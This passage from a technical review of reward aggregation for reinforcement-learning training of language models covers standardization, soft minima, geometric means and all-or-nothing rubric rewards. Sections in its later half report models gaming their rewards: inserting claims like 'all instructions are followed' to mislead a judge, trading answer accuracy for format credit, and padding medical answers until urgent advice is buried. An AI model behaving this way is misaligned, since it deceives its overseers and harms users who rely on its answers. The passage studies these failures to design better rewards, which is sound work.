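(w·r_ij − w·mean_j) / (w·std_j) = (r_ij − mean_j) / std_j

because the weight multiplies the mean and the standard deviation too. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.) The priority weights in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics would all disappear in this way.

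The same cancellation can ruin training when a developer relies on a small weight to keep an extra reward harmless. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks with ordinary GRPO, adding a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed the task, the attempts differed in little besides this extra reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled it up to full size. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended up succeeding at most 1% of the time. Removing only the division restored the success rate reached without the extra reward.

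A weight applied after standardizing does have an effect. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains a model to judge the safety of AI agents, weights three standardized yes-or-no scores by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 before adding them. Under a minimum, such a weight can change which rule is lowest, though not always in the intended direction. If a response has standardized scores of −0.5 for privacy and −0.8 for tone, doubling the privacy score to −1.0 makes privacy the lowest. But if the scores are +0.5 and +0.8, privacy is already the lowest, and doubling it to +1.0 makes tone the lowest instead. The extra weight lowers the privacy score only in responses that are below the group's average on privacy. Montero and colleagues tested weights both before and after standardizing, and the results depend on the soft minimum's temperature.

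Weights may also fail because one reward is easier to earn. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME barely changed. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

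### Rare failures and common failures

For a yes-or-no rule, the standardized scores depend only on p, the share of the group that passes. According to the appendix to *SPPO* (2026), a pass scores +√((1 − p)/p) and a failure scores −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of 16, the scores are:

| Responses that fail | Score for a failure | Score for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| 4 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
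| 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 12 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 15 | −0.26 | +3.87 |

(Liu and colleagues' examples use the version of the standard deviation that divides by n − 1, which changes 3.87 to 3.75 and 0.26 to 0.25.)

When rule scores are summed, dividing by the standard deviation gives equal extra emphasis to rare passes and rare failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division gives a small improvement in the pass rate p a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 when half the responses pass and 4.13 when either one or fifteen of the 16 pass.

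Taking the minimum keeps the emphasis on rare failures but loses most of the emphasis on rare passes. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses leak an address and that one of those 15 is also rude. The one response that keeps the address private scores +3.87 for privacy but only +0.26 for tone, so its minimum is +0.26. The 14 polite leaks get −0.26 and the rude leak gets −3.87. If the rest of the batch looked the same, standardizing these minima over the batch, as Montero and colleagues do with their soft minima, would turn them into +0.80 for the private response, +0.22 for each polite leak and −3.83 for the rude one. Training would then reinforce the 14 polite leaks and discourage only the rude one.

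A hard minimum of the raw yes-or-no scores does the opposite. Only the private, polite response scores 1, so its advantage is +3.87, while each leak has an advantage of −0.26.

### Equalizing the gap between pass and fail

Even a single judge that scores every rule may separate good responses from bad ones more sharply on some rules than on others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. In an equally weighted average, a criterion with twice the gain has twice the influence.

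The obvious correction uses correct labels to shift and rescale each criterion's scores so that failures average 0 and passes average 1. Fan and colleagues tried it on two datasets, using the logits of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge. They measured how often the average score correctly ordered a whole group of responses by the number of criteria each met. The correction lowered this rate from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on the other.

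The reason is that when the judge barely distinguishes passes from failures on a criterion, stretching that small gap to 1 also magnifies the judge's random errors. The original imbalance hurts some comparisons, but it helps when the better response happens to meet the high-gain criteria. On the first dataset, the judge ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

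Fan and colleagues' alternative limits only the extreme scores. For each prompt, it pools all the scores, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and clips every score to the range between the two clusters' medians. Clipping raised the shares of correctly ordered groups to 77.22% and 16.11%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the shares rose from 84.89% to 85.37% and from 36.99% to 42.12%. Converting the logits to probabilities also limits extremes, but it pushed between 57% and 94% of the scores almost to 0 or 1. When Fan and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on writing tasks, its score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw logits, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping.

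These results are all for averages, where each criterion's offset cancels. A minimum would need the correction more, because offsets affect which rule is lowest, but noise would probably affect it more too, because it selects the score that an error has lowered the most. Clipping can't easily replace the correction because it applies the same range to all criteria, so a strict criterion stays strict. With clipped scores, a hard minimum would also give the same reward to every response with at least one score at the bottom of the range.

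### Fixed reference points

Developers can give each rule's scale a fixed meaning instead of comparing responses with each other. For example, they can have people label a sample of responses and set 0.5 at the border between obeying and breaking the rule. A shared function such as the log-sigmoid can then reduce the value of gains far above that border. A conjunctive reward needs only the border. Similarly, the head-count measure of poverty in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article requires a meaningful zero for each person and no other comparison between people.

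Fixed reference points take work to maintain. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error in a judge's strictness, but not its disagreements with people about particular essays. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts between model versions. Standardizing scores within the group removes a uniform shift automatically.

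The two approaches differ most when every sampled response breaks a rule. Suppose all 16 responses leak the address and a yes-or-no privacy model gives each of them 0. On a fixed scale, the hard minimum is 0 for every response, so the policy learns nothing about any rule from the group. Standardizing also sets each privacy score to 0, but here 0 is the group average, and the scores would be the same if no response had leaked the address. A response that is worse than average on accuracy or tone still gets a negative minimum, so the policy keeps learning those rules even though every response leaks the address.

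Suppose rule scores are graded, with privacy scores between 0.05 and 0.15 and all other scores above 0.5. On a fixed scale, privacy is the lowest score in every response, so the minimum trains the policy on privacy alone. Standardizing each rule's scores puts privacy on a comparable scale, so other rules can also have the lowest score, but it also stretches the narrow privacy range so much that the mildest leak scores like a success.

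## The soft minimum and its temperature

Once the rule scores share a scale, a developer can decide how strongly the lowest one should dominate the reward. A soft minimum has a setting for this. For M rule scores, the formula is

S_k = −(1/k) · ln( (1/M) · Σ_j exp(−k·r_j) )

where k is a positive number, the sharpness, and 1/k is the temperature. The exponential turns low scores into large numbers, so they dominate the average inside the brackets. The logarithm and the factor −1/k convert that average back to the scale of the scores. Montero and colleagues apply the formula to standardized scores in their method, RVPO, and call k the risk coefficient.

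The formula is much older than language models. Li, Beirami and colleagues study the corresponding soft maximum of losses in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), and cite uses from 1972 in optimization and in decision-making under risk. In finance it is known as the entropic risk measure.

### From the average to the minimum

When k is close to zero, exp(−k·r_j) is approximately 1 − k·r_j. The average of these terms is 1 − k·r̄, where r̄ is the average score, and the logarithm of that is approximately −k·r̄. Multiplying by −1/k gives r̄, so the soft minimum approaches the plain average.

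For large k, let m be the lowest score and take exp(−k·m) out of the sum:

S_k = m − (1/k) · ln( (1/M) · Σ_j exp(−k·(r_j − m)) )

Every term in the new sum is at most 1, and the term for the lowest score is exactly 1, so the sum lies between 1 and M. Therefore

m ≤ S_k ≤ m + (ln M)/k

and the soft minimum approaches the hard minimum as k grows. It also never exceeds the average. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of exp(−k·r_j) is at least exp(−k·r̄), and taking −(1/k)·ln of both sides gives S_k ≤ r̄.

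Because of the (ln M)/k term, longer lists of rules need a higher sharpness k. To guarantee a result within 0.05 of the lowest score, k must be at least about 22 for three rules and 57 for the 17 criteria in Montero and colleagues' longest rubrics.

Some versions leave out the 1/M, which lowers every result by (ln M)/k. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding bounds for a soft maximum, and reversing the signs shows that this version is always at or below the hard minimum. The shift cancels when the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, but not when it standardizes over a batch of prompts with different numbers of rules, as RVPO does. At k = 0.5, the result for a prompt with 17 rules would fall by 2.4 points more than the result for one with five, so RVPO keeps the 1/M.

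Differentiating S_k with respect to one rule score gives that rule's weight:

w_j = exp(−k·r_j) / Σ_l exp(−k·r_l)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The table shows them for response C (0.95, 0.2, 0.95), which leaks an address, along with the advantages of all four responses in the running example.

| Aggregation | C's reward | Weight on C's privacy score | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C | Advantage of D |
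|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 33% | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| k = 1 | 0.633 | 51% | +0.19 | +1.53 | −0.59 | −1.13 |
| k = 5 | 0.41 | 96% | −0.51 | +1.30 | −1.33 | +0.53 |
| k = 20 | 0.255 | over 99.9% | −0.69 | +1.21 | −1.24 | +0.72 |
| Hard minimum | 0.20 | 100% | −0.73 | +1.21 | −1.21 | +0.73 |

At k = 1, C's reward is only 0.067 below its average score, but its advantage is already negative. A, B and C tie under the average, so even a small penalty for uneven scores separates them, and dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the difference. D, the slightly worse version of B, ranks above C once k exceeds about 1.25, and above A once k exceeds about 1.94. Beyond that, the four responses rank in the same order as under the hard minimum.

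Because no weight is zero, the soft minimum also helps protect scores above the lowest from falling, although they don't affect a hard minimum. If A's accuracy and privacy both fell from 0.9 to 0.3, its soft minimum with k = 5 would fall from 0.50 to 0.30. With k = 20, it would fall only from 0.355 to 0.30, so this protection weakens as k rises.

Other fields use the formula mainly because it is smooth. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), which studies how to guide generative models, explains that the gradient of a worst-case objective jumps wherever two objectives tie for worst. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) removes the jump with the same log-sum-exp formula. The benefit may be small in practice, since the method in *Learning Where to Steer* made progress with the hard version too. Policy training never differentiates the aggregation formula, so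 the soft minimum affects training only by changing the rewards.

### Why k depends on the scale

The weights of two rules a and b have the ratio

w_a / w_b = exp(k·(r_b − r_a))

so only the product of k and the gap between the scores matters. In response C the gap is 0.75. The privacy score therefore has 2.1 times the weight of either other score at k = 1, 43 times at k = 5 and 3.3 million times at k = 20. If the rule models scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a k of 0.5 would produce the same weights as a k of 5 does now.

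The effect of a given k therefore depends on the scale of the scores. For the Mistral judge that Fan and colleagues tested, the mean reward gain (the gap between passes and failures) was about 22 when the scores were log-odds and 0.71 when they were probabilities. If a response's scores on two rules differ by that much, a k of 1 gives the lower score about twice the weight of the higher one on the probability scale, which is close to an average. On the log-odds scale it gives the lower score more than three billion times the weight, which is effectively a hard minimum. Getting the two-to-one weighting on log-odds would take a k of about 0.03.

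Standardizing the scores within the group gives them the same spread, but the effect of a given k still depends on how the scores are distributed. C's standardized scores are +1.14, −1.61 and +1.34, so at k = 1 privacy has 90% of the weight instead of 51%. For yes-or-no rules at the same k, a failure has about 7 times the weight of a pass when half the group fails and 62 times when only one response in 16 does.

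According to Montero and colleagues, the best k also depends on group size, the number of rules and how much the rules conflict. Group size limits how far a standardized score can be from zero. The limit for a group of G is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for the groups of four in their tool-calling experiments and 3.87 for the groups of 16 in their rubric experiments.

Developers can also give each rule its own sharpness. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) first subtracts each objective's value from an ideal value and multiplies this shortfall by a priority weight. Because a shortfall is never negative, a larger weight always makes a rule count for more. This is not true of a weight on a standardized score, which can be negative.

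### The variance approximation

For small k, the soft minimum is approximately the average minus a penalty for uneven scores. To derive this, Montero and colleagues write each score as r_j = r̄ + δ_j, where δ_j is its deviation from the response's average. Then

S_k = r̄ − (1/k) · ln( (1/M) · Σ_j exp(−k·δ_j) )

When k·δ_j is small, exp(−k·δ_j) is approximately 1 − k·δ_j + k²·δ_j²/2. The deviations add up to zero, so the average of the exponentials is approximately 1 + k²·v/2, where v is the variance of the scores across the rules. Since ln(1 + y) is close to y for small y,

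S_k ≈ r̄ − (k/2)·v

For response C, v is 0.125. At k = 1 the approximation gives 0.638, close to the true 0.633, and at k = 5 it gives 0.39 instead of 0.41. At k = 20 the true soft minimum is 0.255, but the approximation gives −0.55, which is below C's lowest score of 0.2. The approximation falls below the lowest score m once k exceeds 2(r̄ − m)/v, which is 8 for C. Montero and colleagues suggest nearly the same quantity, averaged over responses, as a rough guide to the scale of k. In their rubric experiments, this average was about 4.4.

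The approximation also fails in a more harmful way if a developer uses it as the reward. Its derivative with respect to one score is

(1/M)·(1 − k·(r_j − r̄))

which is negative for any score more than 1/k above the response's average. In C, accuracy is 0.25 above the average, so with k = 5 the policy could raise this reward by making the answer less accurate. Lowering C's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the approximation from 0.388 to 0.390. The true soft minimum cannot do this, since all its weights are positive.

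Variance also doesn't distinguish scores above the average from scores below it. The score lists (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 1.0) have the same average and variance, so the approximation gives both 0.40 at k = 5. The soft minimum is 0.40 for the first list, which has one bad failure, and 0.48 for the second.

Li, Beirami and colleagues show that, for every k, the exact penalty (the gap between the average and the soft minimum) is the KL divergence from equal weights to the weights w_j, divided by k. Training uses the same measure for policy drift. For C at k = 5, the divergence is 1.447, so the soft minimum is 0.70 − 1.447/5 ≈ 0.41.

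### An adversary that pays to reweight the scores

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, arrive at the soft minimum by another route. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They imagine an adversary that reweights the scores to make the reward as low as possible, but pays a cost for moving away from the original weights. With equal original weights, the result is

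min_q [ Σ_j q_j·r_j + (1/k) · Σ_j q_j·ln(M·q_j) ]

where the adversary's weights q_j add up to 1. The first sum is the reweighted average, and the second is the KL divergence of the new weights from equal ones.

At the minimum, a small shift of weight from one score to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires

r_j + (1/k)·(ln(M·q_j) + 1)

to be the same for every j. So ln q_j equals −k·r_j plus a constant, and the adversary's weights are exactly the gradient weights w_j. Putting them back into the formula makes the cost equal to S_k − Σ_j q_j·r_j. The reweighted average cancels and leaves S_k.

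For C at k = 5, the adversary puts 96% of the weight on privacy. This lowers the weighted average to 0.234, and the penalty for reweighting adds 0.177, for a total of 0.41. As k grows, the penalty disappears and the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, as in the worst-case game. As k approaches zero, the penalty becomes too large for any reweighting, and the result is the unweighted average.

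This derivation also explains why the variance approximation is wrong when it gives a reward below the lowest score. A reweighted average can't be below the lowest score, and the penalty for reweighting is never negative, so no choice by the adversary can produce such a reward. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, two of which give a suspect response a low score. At high sharpness, the variance formula gives a reward below both of those scores.

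The original weights don't have to be equal. Giving privacy twice the original weight of the other rules has the same effect on the weights w_j as lowering its score by (ln 2)/k, which is 0.14 at k = 5 and 0.035 at k = 20. The extra weight therefore matters less as the soft minimum gets sharper. Listing nearly the same rule twice has a similar effect, so two overlapping privacy criteria already give privacy extra weight.

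#### What the derivation assumes

Hahami and colleagues apply the formula to a distribution of possible rewards for one response, such as the scores several reward models give its overall quality. Each score is an uncertain estimate of the same reward, so a low score is a reason to suspect that the reward is low.

Rule scores measure different things, so C's 0.2 for privacy and 0.95 for tone can both be exactly right. The adversary therefore has to represent something else, such as doubt about which rule matters most for this response, or the developer's unwillingness to trade one rule for another. The algebra is the same, but evidence about how often reward models make mistakes no longer helps to choose k.

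Two of their recommendations depend on the original interpretation. For simplicity, they set 1/k equal to the coefficient on the policy's drift penalty, though they note that the two serve different purposes. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, k would be 25, which is close to a hard minimum for three scores between 0 and 1. They also recommend the variance formula when there are only a few reward models, because a few readings are not enough to estimate the shape of a distribution. This reason to avoid the exact formula does not apply to a list of rule scores, which is not a sample from a distribution.

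The soft minimum's pessimism is also an assumption, since it comes only from including an adversary that tries to lower the reward. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper leads instead to a soft maximum, which gives an uncertain response a score above its average.

### Geometric and power means

Other smooth formulas also penalize a single low score. The geometric mean is

G = (r_1 · … · r_M)^(1/M)

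and its derivative with respect to r_j is G/(M·r_j), as Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, point out in their work on language models that modify drug molecules. The relative weight of two rules depends on the ratio of their scores, so the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 matters as much as the difference between 0.4 and 0.8. C's geometric mean is 0.565, with 70% of the total weight on privacy. A gets 0.624 and D 0.616, so the rude answer still ranks above the mediocre one, unlike under a soft minimum with k above 1.94.

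The geometric mean has no temperature to set, and multiplying all the scores by 10 does not change the relative weights. But it needs a meaningful zero and is not defined for negative scores. A score of 0 makes the whole reward 0, so with yes-or-no scores the geometric mean is a conjunctive reward.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If C's privacy score were 0.02, raising it to 0.03 would add about 0.04 to the geometric mean. The soft minimum's weights add up to 1, so an error of 0.01 in one score can change the soft minimum by at most 0.01. This difference matters if a rule model's lowest scores are noisy.

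The average and the geometric mean belong to the family of power means, which raise each score to a power p, average the results and take the p-th root. A p of 1 gives the average, p approaching 0 gives the geometric mean, and p approaching minus infinity gives the minimum. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) uses power means to combine judges' verdicts. It combines scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.848 with p = −1 and 0.773 with p = −10. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses the same range, from the weighted sum to the worst case, in its theory of training with several objectives.

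Montero and colleagues show that the soft minimum is the logarithm of a power mean with p = −k, taken over exp(r_j) instead of r_j. The exponential is always positive, so the formula can handle the negative scores that standardizing produces.

### The sum of log-sigmoids

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier smooth conjunction for training language models. In that paper, a response is good on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models trained on pairs of responses, the probability that a response is good is σ(r_j − ref_j), where ref_j is the reference's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function.

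If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The reward is the logarithm of that product:

u = Σ_j ln σ(r_j − ref_j)

The reward is defined as ln p because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. With ln p as the reward, this factor is a power of p.

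The derivative of the log-sigmoid sum with respect to r_j is 1 − σ(r_j − ref_j), the probability that the response is not good on that property. It is close to 1 when r_j is far below the reference and close to 0 when r_j is far above it, so a rule has little effect on the gradient once a response clearly satisfies it. Each rule's weight depends only on that rule, so a large weight on one does not reduce the weight on another. Suppose a response is 8 points below the reference on privacy and 4 points below on tone. A soft minimum with k = 1 puts 98% of its weight on privacy and 2% on tone, so improving the tone hardly raises the reward. The log-sigmoid sum gives both rules a weight above 0.98, so the policy can raise its reward by improving either.

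Wang and colleagues compare two responses on two properties. The first has a 0.9 probability of being good on each property, while the second has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum because their log-odds have the same total. The probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45, so the log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 in probability.

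The sum still allows limited compensation. With three rules, a response that has a probability of 0.5 on each scores 0.125 overall. A response with a privacy probability below 0.125 cannot score higher than that, however good its accuracy and tone.

The product of the separate probabilities and their hard minimum are both ways to estimate the probability that a response passes every rule. The product assumes that the judgements are independent. The minimum is correct if a response that passes the hardest rule always passes the easier ones, because the probability of passing them all is then the lowest of the separate probabilities. When the judgements tend to agree, the product is too low.

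The method also needs a reference for every rule. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used an estimate of the 85th-percentile score. Subtracting the reference removes the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores. In their experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum outperformed the raw sum on helpfulness and harmlessness together at every strength of the drift penalty.

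### Two conjunctions in one experiment

Gao and colleagues used both a geometric mean and a soft minimum. In their tasks, a language model must modify a molecule so that its deficient properties improve by a set margin while its other properties stay within a tolerance. Software predicts each property, and a sigmoid centred on the target turns the prediction into a score between 0 and 1.

One version takes the geometric mean of these scores and trains with GRPO. The other standardizes each score within the group, as GDPO does. Standardized scores can be negative, which the geometric mean cannot handle, so this version combines them with a soft minimum at k = 1. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on property combinations close to its training data. A molecule succeeds if it meets all the improvement and tolerance requirements, and similarity measures how much of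 the original structure it keeps.

| Training | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, average | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean and sigmoid | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, average | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, soft minimum and sigmoid | 47.0% | 0.59 |

With averaging, both algorithms made the model worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to properties that are easy to improve at the expense of others. Either conjunction reversed the decline, and rescaling the scores with the sigmoid added about another 9 or 10 percentage points. Part of the benefit therefore came from their scale.

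The results do not show which conjunction is better. The geometric mean was 1.9 points ahead with Mistral, but the soft minimum was ahead with a Llama model, 43.4% to 40.3%. One version also standardizes before combining the scores and the other after, so the comparison does not isolate the formula. With the sigmoid, the geometric mean is closely related to Wang and colleagues' method, since its logarithm is an average of log-sigmoids. It ranks molecules exactly as the sum of those log-sigmoids would, but with different gaps between rewards.

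## Whether stricter aggregation stops rules from being traded away

In the molecule experiment, training on the average of several scores left the model worse than before. Gao and colleagues give a geometric explanation in which a weighted sum can, depending on how the properties trade off, push the policy to an extreme that sacrifices one of them. Suppose a policy can learn to score (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) or (0.5, 0.5) on two rules. With equal weights, both extremes average 0.55 and the balanced option averages 0.50. With any other weights, one extreme averages more than 0.55 and the balanced option still averages 0.50. The minimum favors the balanced option, which scores 0.5 against 0.2 for either extreme.

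### Accuracy falls while the reward rises

Yuan and colleagues recorded a clear case of a rule being traded away while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of three scores between 0 and 1. One checked the final answer, and another checked the format, a block of reasoning followed by a block with the answer. The third gave full credit to responses of up to 2,800 tokens, with credit falling to zero at 3,000.

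Between steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores rose by a combined 0.70, more than offsetting the 0.17 drop in accuracy. This can happen even when all three scores are correct, because a short, well-formatted wrong answer gets 2 points, while a correct answer that fails on format and length gets 1.

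Accuracy was then hard to recover because, as wrong answers became more common, more groups contained no correct answer to reinforce. If accuracy were 0.09 on every problem, 47% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and the share would be higher if some problems were harder than others. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in.

The proposed remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. A score gets more weight if its running average is below that of the other scores, if it is unstable, or if it has stopped improving. The method computes a number for each signal and multiplies the three, so a score gets the most weight when all three apply. At step 40, the first signal alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the other two scores about 0.2 each. The tidy wrong answer would then earn 0.4 and the untidy correct one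 2.6.

The table shows results after training, as percentages averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. GDPO standardizes each score within the group before adding them.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, accuracy counts double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
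| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Doubling the weight on accuracy recovered less than half the loss, which is unsurprising because it only makes the untidy correct answer score the same as the tidy wrong one. Adaptive weights gave the best accuracy but lowered the other two scores. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 32.0%, while the format score fell from 93.4 to 42.7 and the length score from 93.4 to 41.8. On AMC, format and length both fell from about 93 to about 74. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, which can hit the 3,000-token limit before the model closes its answer block. A developer who valued the three scores equally would prefer the equal weights, whose overall average was 75.4, compared with 66.8 for the adaptive weights.

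In a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights raised accuracy from 8.5% before training to 15.9%, so there was no collapse. Adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%, with nearly the same format and length results as equal weights. The algorithm also mattered, since GDPO with equal weights kept most of the Qwen3 model's accuracy, and so did PPO, at 54.3%. These are single training runs, so small differences between methods mean little, but the 18-point fall under GRPO is unlikely to be due to chance.

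The same trade appeared when models had to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. On one dataset, equal weights raised a Llama model's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 while correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, the correct answer was Rob Davies. The model cited the passage that contained his name but described a government department instead of naming him. Adaptive weights raised both scores, to 77.0 for citations and 65.3 for correctness.

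*Focal Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics by moving weight away from criteria that the policy already tends to meet. In both methods the reward for a single response is still a weighted sum, so good scores can make up for a bad one.

### Rewarding only full compliance

A conjunctive reward removes that possibility. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one at Meta while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A fine-tuned judge checked each response against a rubric, and the study compared three rewards based on the judge's verdicts. The conjunctive reward was 1 if the response met every criterion and 0 otherwise, the second was the fraction of criteria met, and the third was the average of those two. The table shows the percentage of benchmark responses that met every criterion.

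| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Half and half | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but there are reasons for caution. The benchmark counts a response only if it meets every criterion, as the all-or-nothing reward does. He and colleagues suggest that this match partly explains the result, as does noise in the judge's verdicts on single criteria. The fraction-met reward was 8 points better on instructions from earlier turns. The half-and-half row also seems to contain an error. Its three scores average 52.8, but the reported average is 55.7, the same as its score for complex instructions. If the three scores are right,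 the mixed reward did slightly worse than the fraction-met reward.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) offers a better test because it measures both full compliance and the share of individual criteria met. It compared the two pure rewards on three models and four benchmarks, using programs to check the simple constraints and a language model to judge the rest. On three of the benchmarks, the all-or-nothing reward did better in seven of nine comparisons on full compliance and in six of nine on the share of criteria met, even though the other reward directly rewards that share. The fourth benchmark reports only one accuracy figure per model, and the all-or-nothing reward did better on two of the three models. The all-or-nothing reward's advantage is therefore not just a result of how *AdvancedIF* scores responses.

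The gap varied a lot by model. The two rewards were about even with Qwen3-4B, while the all-or-nothing reward scored higher in every comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama 3.2 3B it scored as much as 10 points higher, but the fraction-met run was unstable, and its accuracy dropped sharply during training. *Rubrics to Tokens* attributes this to profile aliasing, which it calls reward ambiguity. Adding a signal that credits or penalizes the particular words responsible for each criterion shrank the 10-point gap to about 2. Some of the apparent harm from compensation may therefore arise because the reward doesn't identify which part of a response was at fault.

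Conjunction also means that a response must meet every added criterion to earn any reward. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found the policy adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean response without such remarks and one requiring a complete final sentence. In a ten-criterion rubric, breaking one of these would forfeit a tenth of the reward under the fraction-met version and all of it under the all-or-nothing version.

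### Medical answers that score higher and get worse

These experiments tested policies on much the same kind of criteria used in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also tested on criteria left out of training. Its main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with a checklist of roughly 30 criteria. The standard reward was a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts. Training ran for 300 steps, with eight responses per prompt and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

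The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the responses on both.

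Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

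The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
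| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

An answer scores more than 6 points higher under the weighted sum if it drops its most important recommendation and mentions one more item. The other two columns use stricter aggregation.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the method that the paper proposes, divides each checklist into two to five groups and pays for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. In the ideal version, the reward is

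R = Σ_k W_k · min_{i in group k} q_i / Σ_k W_k

where q_i is 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if not, and W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k. This is a hard minimum within each group and a weighted average across groups.

Suppose a group has eight criteria and the policy meets each one 80% of the time, independently. Meeting any one criterion raises the group's score only when the other seven are also met, which happens 21% of the time. If the other seven are almost always met, meeting the last one adds nearly the group's full weight to the reward. The policy therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion in a group it usually fails.

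One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its checklist has 32 criteria, including one worth 8 points for stating that the pain followed an accident and one worth 10 for listing urgent warning signs. ProRubric turns these into four groups covering emergency recognition, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. A language model writes a description of each group in advance, ending with a condition for failing it. For instance, a response fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

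The paper compares many variants. All results in the table are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
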